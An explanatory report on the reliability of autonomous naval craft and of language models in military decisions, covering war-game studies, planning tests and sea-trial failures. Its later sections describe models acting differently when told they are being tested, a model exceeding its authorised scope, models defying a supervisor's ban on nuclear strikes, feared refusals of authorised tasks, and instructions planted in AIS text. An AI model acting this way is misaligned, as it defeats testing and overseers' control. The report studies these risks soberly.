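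Designers can replace the vague words with numbers. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes a method that turns distance, speed and manoeuvrability into a degree of avoidance, such as "slightly adjust" or "strongly avoid". This makes the software predictable, but its designers choose where one degree ends and the next begins, and an experienced captain might choose differently. The same review cites an analysis of 513 collisions in which breaches of the rules were the largest contributing factor, so even software that follows the rules perfectly must cope with people who break them.

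Tests with several vessels have succeeded, but only under narrow conditions. In *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026), two vessels each planned their own movements and predicted the other's ten times a second. They got through every encounter without colliding or breaking the rules. In a crossing, the give-way vessel began turning to starboard within two seconds and made most of the manoeuvre, while the other vessel predicted that the give-way vessel would pass behind it. But both vessels ran the same planner, so each had a good model of the other, and a fishing skipper or an enemy crew would be harder to predict.

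Gonzalez, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution*, put eight small boats on a river in an area of 100 by 60 metres and had them "rescue" 40 simulated swimmers. Each boat scored its possible courses and speeds roughly like this:

score = w₁ × progress with rescues + w₂ × obeying the collision rules + w₃ × staying in the area

The rescue behaviour came from training in simulation, and engineers wrote the other two parts by hand. In a second test, four boats worked while another vessel tried to block them. Gonzalez and colleagues report high team performance without collisions.

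The collision rules were not enough on their own, because they don't resolve emergencies at very close range and the river current could push boats together. A separate safety filter therefore overrode the controls to keep the boats 13 metres apart. It was designed for the worst case, in which every neighbouring boat turns hard towards the boat at full speed. This is a sensible precaution, especially since the Navy's own test boats have collided. But if the boat were escorting a warship, an enemy could exploit the filter by driving straight at the boat to push it out of position. Raising the weight w₁ also makes the boat more likely to break the rules for the sake of its mission, so somebody has to decide how much risk to passing ferries a mission justifies.

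### Late, lost and false messages

Boats that work together must also keep working when messages between them are lost. *AgentComm-Bench* (Bansal and Gangwani, 2026) is a benchmark that tests this in a simulation of four vehicles on a 20-by-20 grid. The simulation has no sea, ships or weapons, so its percentages are not estimates of how a naval force would perform. It is useful for showing how different kinds of bad communication cause different kinds of failure.

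The vehicles have three tasks. In navigation, a coordinator sends each vehicle its next destination. In search, the coordinator sends each vehicle to a series of zones to look for hidden targets. In shared perception, the vehicles combine their detections into a common picture. Bansal and Gangwani apply six impairments, one at a time, and increase each in steps. The table gives the share of destinations that vehicles reached in the navigation task with each impairment at its worst.

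| Impairment | Destinations reached |
|---|---|
| None | 96.7% |
| Messages arrive half a second late | 65.8% |
| Vehicles' clocks disagree by up to 10 steps | 52.2% |
| 40 percent of observations are corrupted | About 49% |
| 80 percent of messages are lost | 10.0% |
| The channel has no capacity left | 3.6% |
| Information is 20 steps out of date | 2.5% |

(The 49 percent follows from the average loss across all six impairments.) A vehicle that received no messages wandered at random and reached 3.6 percent of its destinations, so old information was slightly worse than none. The benchmark exaggerates the danger because its vehicles carry no plan, while a real boat could store its whole route before leaving port.

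Sending every message twice raised the success rate from 10.0 to 21.9 percent. If each copy has an 80 percent chance of being lost, both are lost 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so 36 percent of messages get through instead of 20. More copies would help further, but to get 95 percent of messages through, the vehicles would have to send each one 14 times, and that much traffic could clog the channel.

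The gain also depends on losses being independent. When Bansal and Gangwani made losses come in bursts, as they often do on real radio links, the doubled messages achieved 17.5 percent against 8.3 percent. When they held the total amount of data constant, so that each copy could carry only half the information, the advantage almost vanished, at 11.4 percent against 10.0 percent. A jammer can both cause bursts of losses and limit the amount of data a link can carry.

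The shared-perception task is the most relevant to weapons. Lost or late messages did not hurt performance, because each vehicle could still detect what was near it. But stale or conflicting messages cut the score from 95.8 to 14.0 out of 100, while vehicles that ignored each other still scored 95.8. The score fell because the software kept every object that any vehicle reported, so each false report added a target that didn't exist.

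This comparison is also a little unfair, since sharing brought no benefit in this task even with perfect communication. Still, the mechanism could easily occur at sea, where a group of boats that accepts any member's report will adopt the errors of its worst-informed member. Bansal and Gangwani suggest a "circuit breaker" that stops the sharing when the channel gets bad. It would have to detect missing messages and also false content, which often arrives over a link that seems to be working perfectly.

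### Plans that survive losses

If boats can't communicate during a mission, planners can prepare for losses beforehand. Gaiewski, Vecherin and colleagues (2026), in *Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems (UASs)*, simulate vehicles that must survey a whole dangerous area and can deliver their data only by returning to base. Robustness means withstanding losses without changing the plan, and resilience means changing the plan to recover from them.

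Their efficient plan splits the area among the vehicles. With three vehicles, the chances of returning are 73, 96 and 97 percent, and all three must return, so the chance of success is

0.7333 × 0.9608 × 0.9714 = 68%

In the robust plan, every vehicle surveys the whole area by a different route. Each has only about a 71 percent chance of returning, but the mission needs just one of them:

1 − (0.2884 × 0.2884 × 0.2941) = 98%

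The resilient plan starts like the efficient one, then sends the surviving vehicles back out to cover whatever the lost ones missed. It also succeeds about 98 percent of the time with three vehicles, and with larger groups it loses fewer vehicles than the robust plan. But it takes longer, and Gaiewski and colleagues assume that preparing a vehicle for another trip takes no time.

All three results assume that the map of dangers is accurate and that each vehicle's loss is independent of the others. If a shared software fault also disabled every vehicle on one mission in ten, the robust plan's success rate would fall from 98 to about 88 percent, and adding vehicles would never raise it above 90 percent.

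One way to guard against shared faults is to build swarms from vehicles that differ. Joshi, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms*, review swarms whose members differ in behaviour, hardware or operating environment (air, land or water). They argue that identical vehicles tend to fail in the same way, and that suitable variety improves performance. They measure resilience by dividing performance under each failure by normal performance and averaging the results.

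An average is a poor measure when an enemy can choose the failure. Suppose one swarm keeps 95 percent of its performance under jamming and 15 percent in smoke, while another keeps 50 percent in both. The first has the higher average, at 55 percent, but an enemy with a smoke generator could reduce it to 15 percent. Variety can also create new dependencies. In one arrangement that Joshi and colleagues describe, a high-flying aircraft relays messages for a group of small drones, so losing that aircraft could cut off the whole group.

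### Several boats and one target

Duplication is harmless in a survey but much riskier in an attack. Suppose three boats that can't communicate are all ordered to sink the same frigate, and each has a 70 percent chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 97 percent. But if the first boat cripples the frigate and the frigate's crew surrenders, that boat can't tell the other two to stop. And if each boat has a 1 percent chance of attacking the wrong ship on the way, the chance that at least one does is nearly 3 percent.

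Spreading the boats over several targets is difficult too. If five boats each pick one of five enemy ships at random, the chance that they all pick different ships is

5! / 5⁵ = 120 / 3,125 = 3.8%

On average, between one and two of the ships will have no attacker. If every boat instead follows the same rule, such as "attack the largest ship", all five will attack the same ship.

A better rule uses an order that each boat can work out on its own. For example, the boats could number the enemy ships from north to south, with boat 1 attacking the first, boat 2 the second and so on. This works as long as every boat identifies the same enemy ships. If boat 2 misses the northernmost ship in haze, the ship it counts as second is really the third, and it attacks boat 3's target. If a boat mistakes a ferry for a warship, its numbering shifts the other way, and it may attack another boat's target or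 the ferry itself.

Position errors make the boats' pictures of the ships around them diverge even when every sensor works. If two boats have their own positions wrong by 4 kilometres in opposite directions, they will report one ship as two, 8 kilometres apart. They might also merge a warship and a nearby trawler into a single contact.

An intermittent link can make a repeated report look like independent confirmation. Suppose a contact initially seems equally likely to be a warship or a trawler, and boat A's sensors raise the probability of a warship to 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1. If boat B independently reaches the same estimate, the odds become 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94 percent. But if B is only passing A's report back, the probability is still 80 percent. Software can prevent this error by labelling each report with its original sensor and time, and counting each observation only once.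 The labels have to stay attached through every relay, including relays through allied systems that may use different formats.

Pre-assigned areas are the simplest protection. If boat 1 may attack only in the northern box and boat 2 only in the southern one, the boundary is all they need to agree on. But the boats miss targets that cross into an undefended box, and they need reliable position data, which jamming may also have taken away.

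### From the simulator to the water

The best evidence on whether success in simulation carries over to real water comes from a boat that collects floating rubbish. Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, trained a controller by trial and error in simulation, then installed it unchanged on a 1.35-metre catamaran. They gave it 15 targets under each of 14 conditions, once in a second simulator and once on the water, for 210 matched pairs of trials. A trial succeeded if the boat passed within 15 centimetres of the target.

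In the 12 conditions where the training simulator had modelled the motors correctly, the controller succeeded in all 180 simulated trials and 179 of the 180 real ones. In the one failure, one of the two thrusters had lost half its power, and the boat missed the target on its first pass but reached it after turning round. The controller tolerated errors of up to 50 pixels in the target's position in the camera image, and errors in the field were usually within 10.

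The other two conditions used a controller trained without the boat's limit on how fast its motors could change speed. The boat's electronics imposed this limit, so going from full reverse to full ahead took up to two seconds. Because it was trained without the limit, the controller swung the boat from side to side and reached only 11 of 15 targets on the water. The second simulator included the limit and gave some warning of the problem, but the controller still reached 14 of 15 targets there. Batista and colleagues had learned about the limit by measuring signals on the real boat. More runs in a simulator that lacked the limit would not have revealed it.

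So simulation can predict success on the water very well when the task is narrow and engineers have measured the things that matter. In these trials, the targets were at most 9 metres away, there were no obstacles, and satellite positioning located the boat to within 2 centimetres. A jammed boat would not have that accuracy. The 179 successes in 180 trials also fall far short of the proof a weapon would need, because even if the trials are independent, they can't rule out a true failure rate of 2.5 percent.

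Batista's boat handled bad information much better than Bansal and Gangwani's vehicles did, mainly because its problem was easier. It always had a goal, and noise only made the goal's location less certain, whereas the simulated vehicles lost their goal when their messages failed. If an armed boat stores its orders before the link drops, it may steer almost as well as before, but like the simulated vehicles, it will lack a valid goal as soon as events make those orders obsolete.

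No matching sea trials exist for AgentComm-Bench or the mission-planning results, so nobody knows how much their percentages would change at sea. Their qualitative findings, such as the harm done by stale reports, are probably more likely to hold there because they follow from how the software combines information and don't depend on waves or motors. The collision-avoidance results fall between the two in how well they are likely to apply, because they came from real boats, but in traffic that was light, slow and mostly running the researchers' own software.

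Batista and colleagues also ran the catamaran with its real camera, and it collected 35 of 40 plastic bottles without help. The other five drifted out of the permitted area, and people had to steer the boat to them. The problem was in the layer above the controller, which chose the next bottle. The equivalent layer on an armed boat would choose which ship to attack. The catamaran's layer had no long-term memory, so it could lose track of a bottle that left the camera's view and sometimes switched back and forth between two bottles that were both in view.

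## Experiments with language models as military decision-makers

In February 2026 a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, became a public argument about reliability. Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that frontier AI systems, the most capable general models, "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons." He acknowledged that such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence, and said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work together on reliability.

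According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the Pentagon held that once it acquires a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose. When talks failed, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Hegseth labelled the company a "supply chain risk".

Anthropic challenged its supply chain risk label in two courts and has so far won in one. On 27 August a federal judge in California permanently blocked the label and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel label under a different law. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude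 from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to a rehearing.

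Neither ruling settles whether Amodei was right about reliability. The Pentagon mostly argued about who decides how the military uses a product, and a buyer could win that argument even if the product were unfit for the job. But the Washington judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised. That matters for a boat out of contact because an unexpected refusal, though it can't sink a ferry, could leave a warship undefended, and nobody could override it over a jammed link.

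Amodei's statement includes no test results or error rates, so the evidence for and against his claim has to come from experiments. His statement concerns general models and has little bearing on the automatic guns that warships have carried for decades or on a narrow ship classifier.

### What a language model would do on a boat

Suppose a commander tells a boat to keep supply craft away from an island without provoking the local coastguard. A route planner can't act on that instruction, but a language model could turn it into a patrol area, a list of contacts to watch and conditions for backing off. It could also propose several plans and direct other software by requesting another radar scan of a contact, sending a destination to the route planner and reading the results.

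Most uncrewed craft in service don't appear to rely on a language model for any of this. Steering and tracking need an answer many times a second. Conventional code can provide one on a small computer, and it always gives the same output for the same input. A large language model may take seconds to answer and may answer the same input differently next time. The most capable models also run in data centres, so a boat that consulted one by radio would lose access to it when it lost contact with its operator. A smaller model could run on board, but it would probably be weaker than most of the models in the experiments below.

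The military has mostly used language models in headquarters. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists US programmes such as Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that Scale AI adapted for planning, and Thunderforge, which drafts plans for the Pacific and European commands under human oversight. A staff officer can reject a bad plan from one of these systems.

### War games on paper

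In 2024 Rivera and colleagues put five off-the-shelf models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of imaginary countries. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), every model escalated at first, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, although peaceful ones were more common overall. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues describe two other 2024 studies in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a US–China war game. Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again unchanged, changed the models' decisions.

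Those models are obsolete, but in 2025 Xu and colleagues reported similar problems in 12 newer ones, including nuclear strikes that a supervisor had forbidden. Stronger reasoning did not remove these problems.

Drinkall's own experiment, which is closer to targeting, used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in 90 simulated crises. All three models sometimes chose civilian targets. Llama ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on them per simulation, and Gemini ordered 0.90. The average score for expected civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. If a model on a week-long patrol drifted in the same way, a test that covered only the first few hours would miss it.

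The most detailed games are in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a King's College London study in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended action and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Both sides moved at once. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war and were described to the models in words, without numbers ranking their severity. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a model's choice with a more extreme one, and disclosed the change only to that model.

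At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. The table shows the share of games in which each model used them or escalated further, and how often it won.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | Full strategic nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
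| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0% | 75% |

GPT-5.2 reached full-scale nuclear war twice, both times because the program imposed an accident on a choice that was already extreme. Gemini reached it once, by deliberate choice. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some kind of concession.

Weapon designers should probably worry most about the deadline result. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne admits that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. But a boat that has lost contact faces many deadlines, such as low fuel, a target about to leave the permitted area or an approval about to expire. A time limit on an approval is a sensible safeguard in ordinary software, but it might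 push a language model that can see the clock to shoot before time runs out. It would be safer to keep the timer in a separate program that can only block shots.

These games have no human players for comparison. In some of them, models were also told that their opportunity might not come again and that they had to press their advantage, so a model that then behaves aggressively is partly following instructions.

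### The same question, asked five times

Jensen and colleagues, from the think tank CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, used a simpler method and collected much more data. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and varied the country and wording to create 9,514 questions. They asked eight models each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 escalation scenarios, a model had to choose between no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, and a threat or use of nuclear force. The options were put in random order on every run.

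The models chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of escalation answers. That looks very different from Payne's 95 percent of games, but a game contains many decisions. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices each, counting both sides. If every choice independently had a 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, then

1 − 0.98³¹ = 47%

of games would include it. So the number of decisions could explain part of the gap. The rest presumably comes from the pressure of an opponent, the roles in the prompts and the different models. Neither figure can stand for "how often AI uses nuclear weapons", and neither can be turned into an error rate for a boat.

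The consistency results carry over better. The models gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43 percent of the escalation questions, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek's model to 72 percent for Google's. For 24 percent of the questions, a model picked a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An operator who asked such a model for advice once could not know whether it would recommend something else if asked again.

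Some of this variation is by design, because Jensen and colleagues left temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, at 1. A designer could lower it to get steadier answers, but that wouldn't make the answers good. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent model in escalation and also chose nuclear use most often. Lowering the temperature also wouldn't stop a model from reacting to details of the question. The rate of nuclear threats and use averaged 31 percent when the model advised North Korea and 10 percent when it advised the United States, a gap that may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which Jensen and colleagues cite, found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

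### Models that behave better in tests

The newest of these experiments raises doubts about testing itself. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Each question described the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost as either high or low, giving 32 combinations, and every model rated each combination ten times. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with one sentence added at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values".

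Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, with decreases in all 20 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview went from 26.8 to almost zero. The reasons behind the answers also seemed to change. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models. With the sentence, this was true of only eight, and civilian deaths had the largest effect for the other 12. This happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support, and there was no clear general increase in the weight they gave to civilians.

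Chupilkin doesn't claim that the models were being deceptive, and few real tests would be so bluntly identified as tests. But reliability estimates from weapons trials all assume that a system behaves in service as it did in testing. Testers of a camera classifier can worry about fog and unfamiliar ships, but testers of a language model also have to worry that the test itself may affect the result. A navy could reduce the problem by feeding the model the same messages in trials as on patrol, with nothing to mark them as a test.

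*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) reports somewhat more encouraging results. It asked models about the 2026 Middle East conflict as it unfolded, giving them only the information available at each point. Their strategic reasoning was often strong, but they were more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on politically ambiguous situations with many actors. At sea, a language model might therefore be more useful for estimating whether the fuel will last than for judging what an unidentified vessel intends.

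### Machine planners against human staff

The strongest results in favour of machines come from the US Air Force's DASH experiments, which began in 2025 and compared software with human staff at planning operations. It isn't clear how much of the software used language models.

In the second experiment, DASH-2, planners received a list of targets and a list of available aircraft and weapons, and had to decide which to use against each target. Human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense (2025), which is about 400 times as fast. Not all of the software's plans would have worked. The U.S. Air Force reported that after two weeks of development the software was about as accurate as the humans, and that in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from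 70 to more than 90 percent.

DASH-3 produced a wider gap between software and people. In the U.S. Air Force's *Human machine teaming in battle management*, Colonel John Ohlund says that the software produced plans in under a minute and that 97 percent of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their plans met that standard. Ohlund also said that his team saw no hallucinations (confident inventions). Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts this with other recent Air Force tests in which planning software made subtle errors.

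These figures are impressive even though the humans did badly, and a planner that beats tired staff officers at coordinating fuel, timing and routes is worth having. But the 97 percent is the best machine's score, while the 48 percent seems to cover the human plans as a whole. The published accounts also don't give the number of plans or say exactly how judges decided that one was valid, and the developer of a weapon would need to know both.

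DASH-2 gave the planners their targets, so a plan to sink a fishing boat could count as viable if somebody had already listed the boat as a warship. The experiment also kept people in charge of the choice. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude speaks of needing "a human to decide this is the right thing to do." Two of the companies' systems produced roughly 300 plans for each problem in an hour, so even a 97 percent success rate would leave about nine bad ones. A person with a working link might spot them, but a boat with a jammed link would carry out whichever plan its software ranked first.

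### Frequent success and dependable success

Current AI can do some very long tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given probability, based on how long a skilled person would need. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) put the 50 percent time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The model's 80 percent time horizon was only about 3 hours.

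Both numbers describe the same model. Someone who wants software written can give the model a 16-hour job, check the result and have it try again if it fails. A navy can't use trial and error when attacking ships, so it needs reliability far above 80 percent.

METR's figures don't extend to the standards a weapon would have to meet, but a crude extrapolation gives some idea of the distance. If failures arrive at a steady rate during a task, and 80 percent of three-hour tasks succeed, then

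chance of success = 0.8^(t/3)

where t is the length of the task in hours. For 99 percent success the task can last about 8 minutes. For 99.9 percent, the illustrative standard of one failure in 1,000, it can last about 48 seconds. The formula isn't quite right even for METR's own numbers, because it predicts 30 percent success at 16 hours and the model managed at least 50. METR's tasks are also mostly software work, and failing to finish a program is nothing like sinking the wrong ship. Newer models would probably do better. The general pattern is likely to survive all this: the horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises.

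A similar calculation applies to a chain of steps. Suppose a mission takes 50 steps, such as reading a message, choosing a search area and matching a contact to the orders, and the model gets each one right 99 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of a mission with no errors is

0.99⁵⁰ = 61%

To get the whole mission right 99 percent of the time, the model could make only about one error in 5,000 steps.

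Error-checking changes this a great deal. If e is the chance of an error at each step and a checker catches and repairs a share c of the errors, then the chance of getting through n steps is

(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

A checker that catches half the errors raises the 61 percent to 78 percent, one that catches 90 percent of them raises it to 95 percent, and one that catches 99 percent raises it to 99.5 percent. So the first calculation, on its own, is a poor argument against using language models. Programmers already get good results from models that make many mistakes, because they can run the program and see whether it works.

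Some steps on an armed boat can't be checked the way code can, by running it. Software can check a proposed route against a chart or recalculate the fuel, but checking that a vessel is hostile takes new evidence. Without a link, the boat may have only the sensors that misled it. A second copy of the same model, given the same report, will tend to repeat the mistake. The boat can correct a wrong turn afterwards, but it has to catch a mistaken identification before it fires.

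Errors may also not be independent. If they cluster in a few difficult missions, more than 61 percent of missions will have no errors, and the rest will have several each.

### From text to torpedoes

In some ways, the war games make models look more dangerous than they might be on an armed boat. The models played heads of state with nuclear weapons, no lives depended on their answers, and some prompts urged them to be bold. A model on a boat could have far fewer options. Its interface could let it only follow a vessel, move away, report when possible, or ask separate software whether a shot is allowed, and the model couldn't launch a missile if the interface didn't offer that option.

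This protection depends on the other software enforcing the menu. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that a new OpenAI model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Writing the limits into the model's instructions is therefore a weaker safeguard than giving the model no control over the firing circuit.

In other ways the games were too easy. The models read clean, mostly accurate text, whereas a model on a boat would read text that other programs had produced from radar echoes and hazy pictures, so "frigate, 95 percent confidence" might describe a ferry. A model that reasoned well from that report would reach a false conclusion and explain it convincingly. The games included accidents, but not jamming, spoofed positions or reports that arrived an hour late. In tests of vehicles working in groups, outdated reports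 were enough to make the group's shared picture of the situation unreliable.

An enemy could also plant instructions in the text the model reads. AIS broadcasts include a ship's name and destination, which its crew types in, and a language model may treat that text as an instruction. Each field holds only 20 characters, but intercepted radio messages and forged reports could carry longer instructions. None of the war games tested this kind of attack.

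The games can't establish how often a language model would attack the wrong ship. They show that small changes in wording, a deadline or the mention of a test can change a model's decision, and this problem seems likely to persist when sensor data is bad. To measure the effect at sea, researchers would have to give a model a simulated boat's actual sensor reports, cut its communications link at unpredictable moments, corrupt some of the data and count wrongful engagements. They would also need naval officers to make the same decisions from the same reports, to tell whether the model was worse than the people it might replace.

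## Sea trials and what went wrong in them

In August 2025, about two dozen uncrewed boats lost contact with their operators during a US Navy test off California when Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, failed worldwide. The boats bobbed in the water for almost an hour, according to a Reuters investigation carried in Military Times' *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* (2026).

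Sea trials combine things that laboratories test separately, such as waves, engines, radios, tired people and software from several firms. The public mostly learns about successful trials from press releases and about failed ones from leaked documents. These sources can't be used to calculate a failure rate, but they do show how these boats fail.

### One network for two dozen boats

Starlink has close to 10,000 satellites, so an enemy would struggle to destroy it by shooting them down, but their number did not help when the whole service failed. A fault in a shared network, like one in shared software, can affect every boat at once.

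The network had already struggled in April 2025, when the navy tested several boats and flying drones together in California. Officials wrote in a safety report seen by Reuters that relying on Starlink had "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". They also faulted radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat. More connection failures disrupted another series of tests in the weeks before the August outage, and their cause wasn't immediately clear.

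An overloaded link can cause harm well before it fails completely. Suppose a shared connection carries 40 megabits a second and each boat sends 5 megabits of video a second. The connection can handle eight boats, but with ten, 10 megabits of unsent video pile up every second, and after a minute the operator is watching pictures 15 seconds old. A boat making 30 knots covers about 230 metres in those 15 seconds. Real networks often drop data instead of queuing it, so the operator sees gaps instead of delays. Boats with onboard object recognition need less capacity because they can send a short report of each contact instead of video.

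Bryan Clark, who studies autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, told Reuters that the benefits of a cheap network available almost everywhere outweigh the risk of an outage. That seems right for a patrol boat that can wait out an hour-long outage, but for an armed boat it depends on what the boat does during that hour.

### What stopping shows

Reuters did not establish why the boats stopped. Their designers may have programmed them to stop when contact ended, one of the lost-link behaviours described earlier. The engines may have idled simply because no steering commands were arriving. Or the people running the test may have called a halt because they could no longer see what the boats were doing.

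Whatever the explanation, the test depended on the communications link. The outage would also count as a successful demonstration of a safety feature only if the designers had programmed the boats to stop when they lost contact. The boats' logs could probably show whether they had. If every boat cut its engine the same number of seconds after its last message, the designers had almost certainly set a timer.

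A boat that stops and drifts can endanger other traffic, and if armed, it can still launch a missile unless separate software or a physical lock prevents it. Reuters did not mention any weapons on the boats in the August test, so the outage doesn't show whether an armed boat would have fired.

### The collision and the capsized boat

A month before the outage, an uncrewed boat stalled during another navy test off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water, as Reuters reported in a story carried by TRT World. Dawn ran the same story as *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), dated 21 August, which puts the collision in July. Saronic built one of the boats and its rival BlackSea the other, but Reuters did not say which one stalled.

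The earlier accident happened on 23 June in a marina at Channel Islands Harbor, where a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out to sea. The uncrewed vessel suddenly accelerated, passed the support boat and capsized it, throwing the support boat's captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention. Four people told Reuters that BlackSea had built the uncrewed vessel. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports that Navy officials would not confirm that it was a GARC, BlackSea's 16-foot boat.

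An anonymous person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomous software.

The stall in July is the clearest case of a software fault, although Reuters did not specify which program failed. The second boat's part in the collision is harder to explain because Reuters did not report whether software or a person was steering it. If software was steering, it either failed to detect the stalled boat or failed to act in time, even though avoiding a stationary boat should be one of the easier tasks for a collision-avoidance program. If a person was steering, the collision is little evidence about the software.

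Faults in the connection between programs are harder to picture. One firm's software may work the throttle and rudder while another's plans the route. Both programs have to use the same units and timing, and the same rules for which one is in control and what happens when messages stop. Suppose the planning software stops sending commands while it restarts. One engineer might program the throttle controller to keep following the last command, and another might program it to stop. Either choice is defensible, but an accident becomes likely if the two firms assumed different ones. An armed boat has more of these connections because its classifier, engagement rules and firing circuit also have to exchange messages.

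The official account of the June accident fits either human error or a software fault. A spokesperson for the navy command responsible told DefenseScoop that a preliminary investigation found the vessel had received an "inadvertent command" that turned on its engine. The navy command did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether the mistake was human or technical. It halted the activity for a safety review and added new procedures.

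The engine should not have responded to that command while the boat was under tow, whoever or whatever sent it. A switch that physically disconnected the engine during towing would have prevented the accident without anyone needing to find the source of the error. The same reasoning supports the mechanical weapon lock suggested earlier.

After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the vessels. The pause doesn't prove that L3Harris's software caused either accident. The Pentagon did not answer questions about the causes, and L3Harris said it stood behind its product.

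### Boats that rejected their orders

The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), in an excerpt reproduced in the Law in Action blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, revealed a separate failure from May 2025. The navy was trying to launch 30 boats that used Lattice, control software made by the defence company Anduril. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, which made them a potential hazard to other vessels. Crews worked through the night and did not finish towing boats ashore until 9 a.m.

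It isn't certain that all 30 failed. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, summarising the same investigation, puts the number at over a dozen, and Anduril itself mentions only "several".

Four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software configuration immediately. The navy told the Journal that the exercise was handled safely. The warning and the navy's statement could both be true, since the sailors were describing what might happen next.

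The link failed in August, but in May the boats appear to have received commands and rejected them. An operator ashore might not be able to tell these failures apart at first, because the boats stop responding in both cases. A navy could therefore lose control of an armed boat whose radio still worked, and a lost-link rule that checks only for a radio signal would not take effect. A safer rule would check whether the boat had recently accepted a valid command.

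The May failure also showed that many boats with the same software can fail together, which was only a hypothetical in the earlier statistics. These boats idled, which was fairly safe, but a shared fault in a classifier might have a less safe result.

Anduril replied that large trials combine systems built on different assumptions and are the right place for such problems to surface. According to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company said it had fixed the fault before testing resumed. It also called the publicised failures a "tiny fraction" of the thousands of tests it runs each year.

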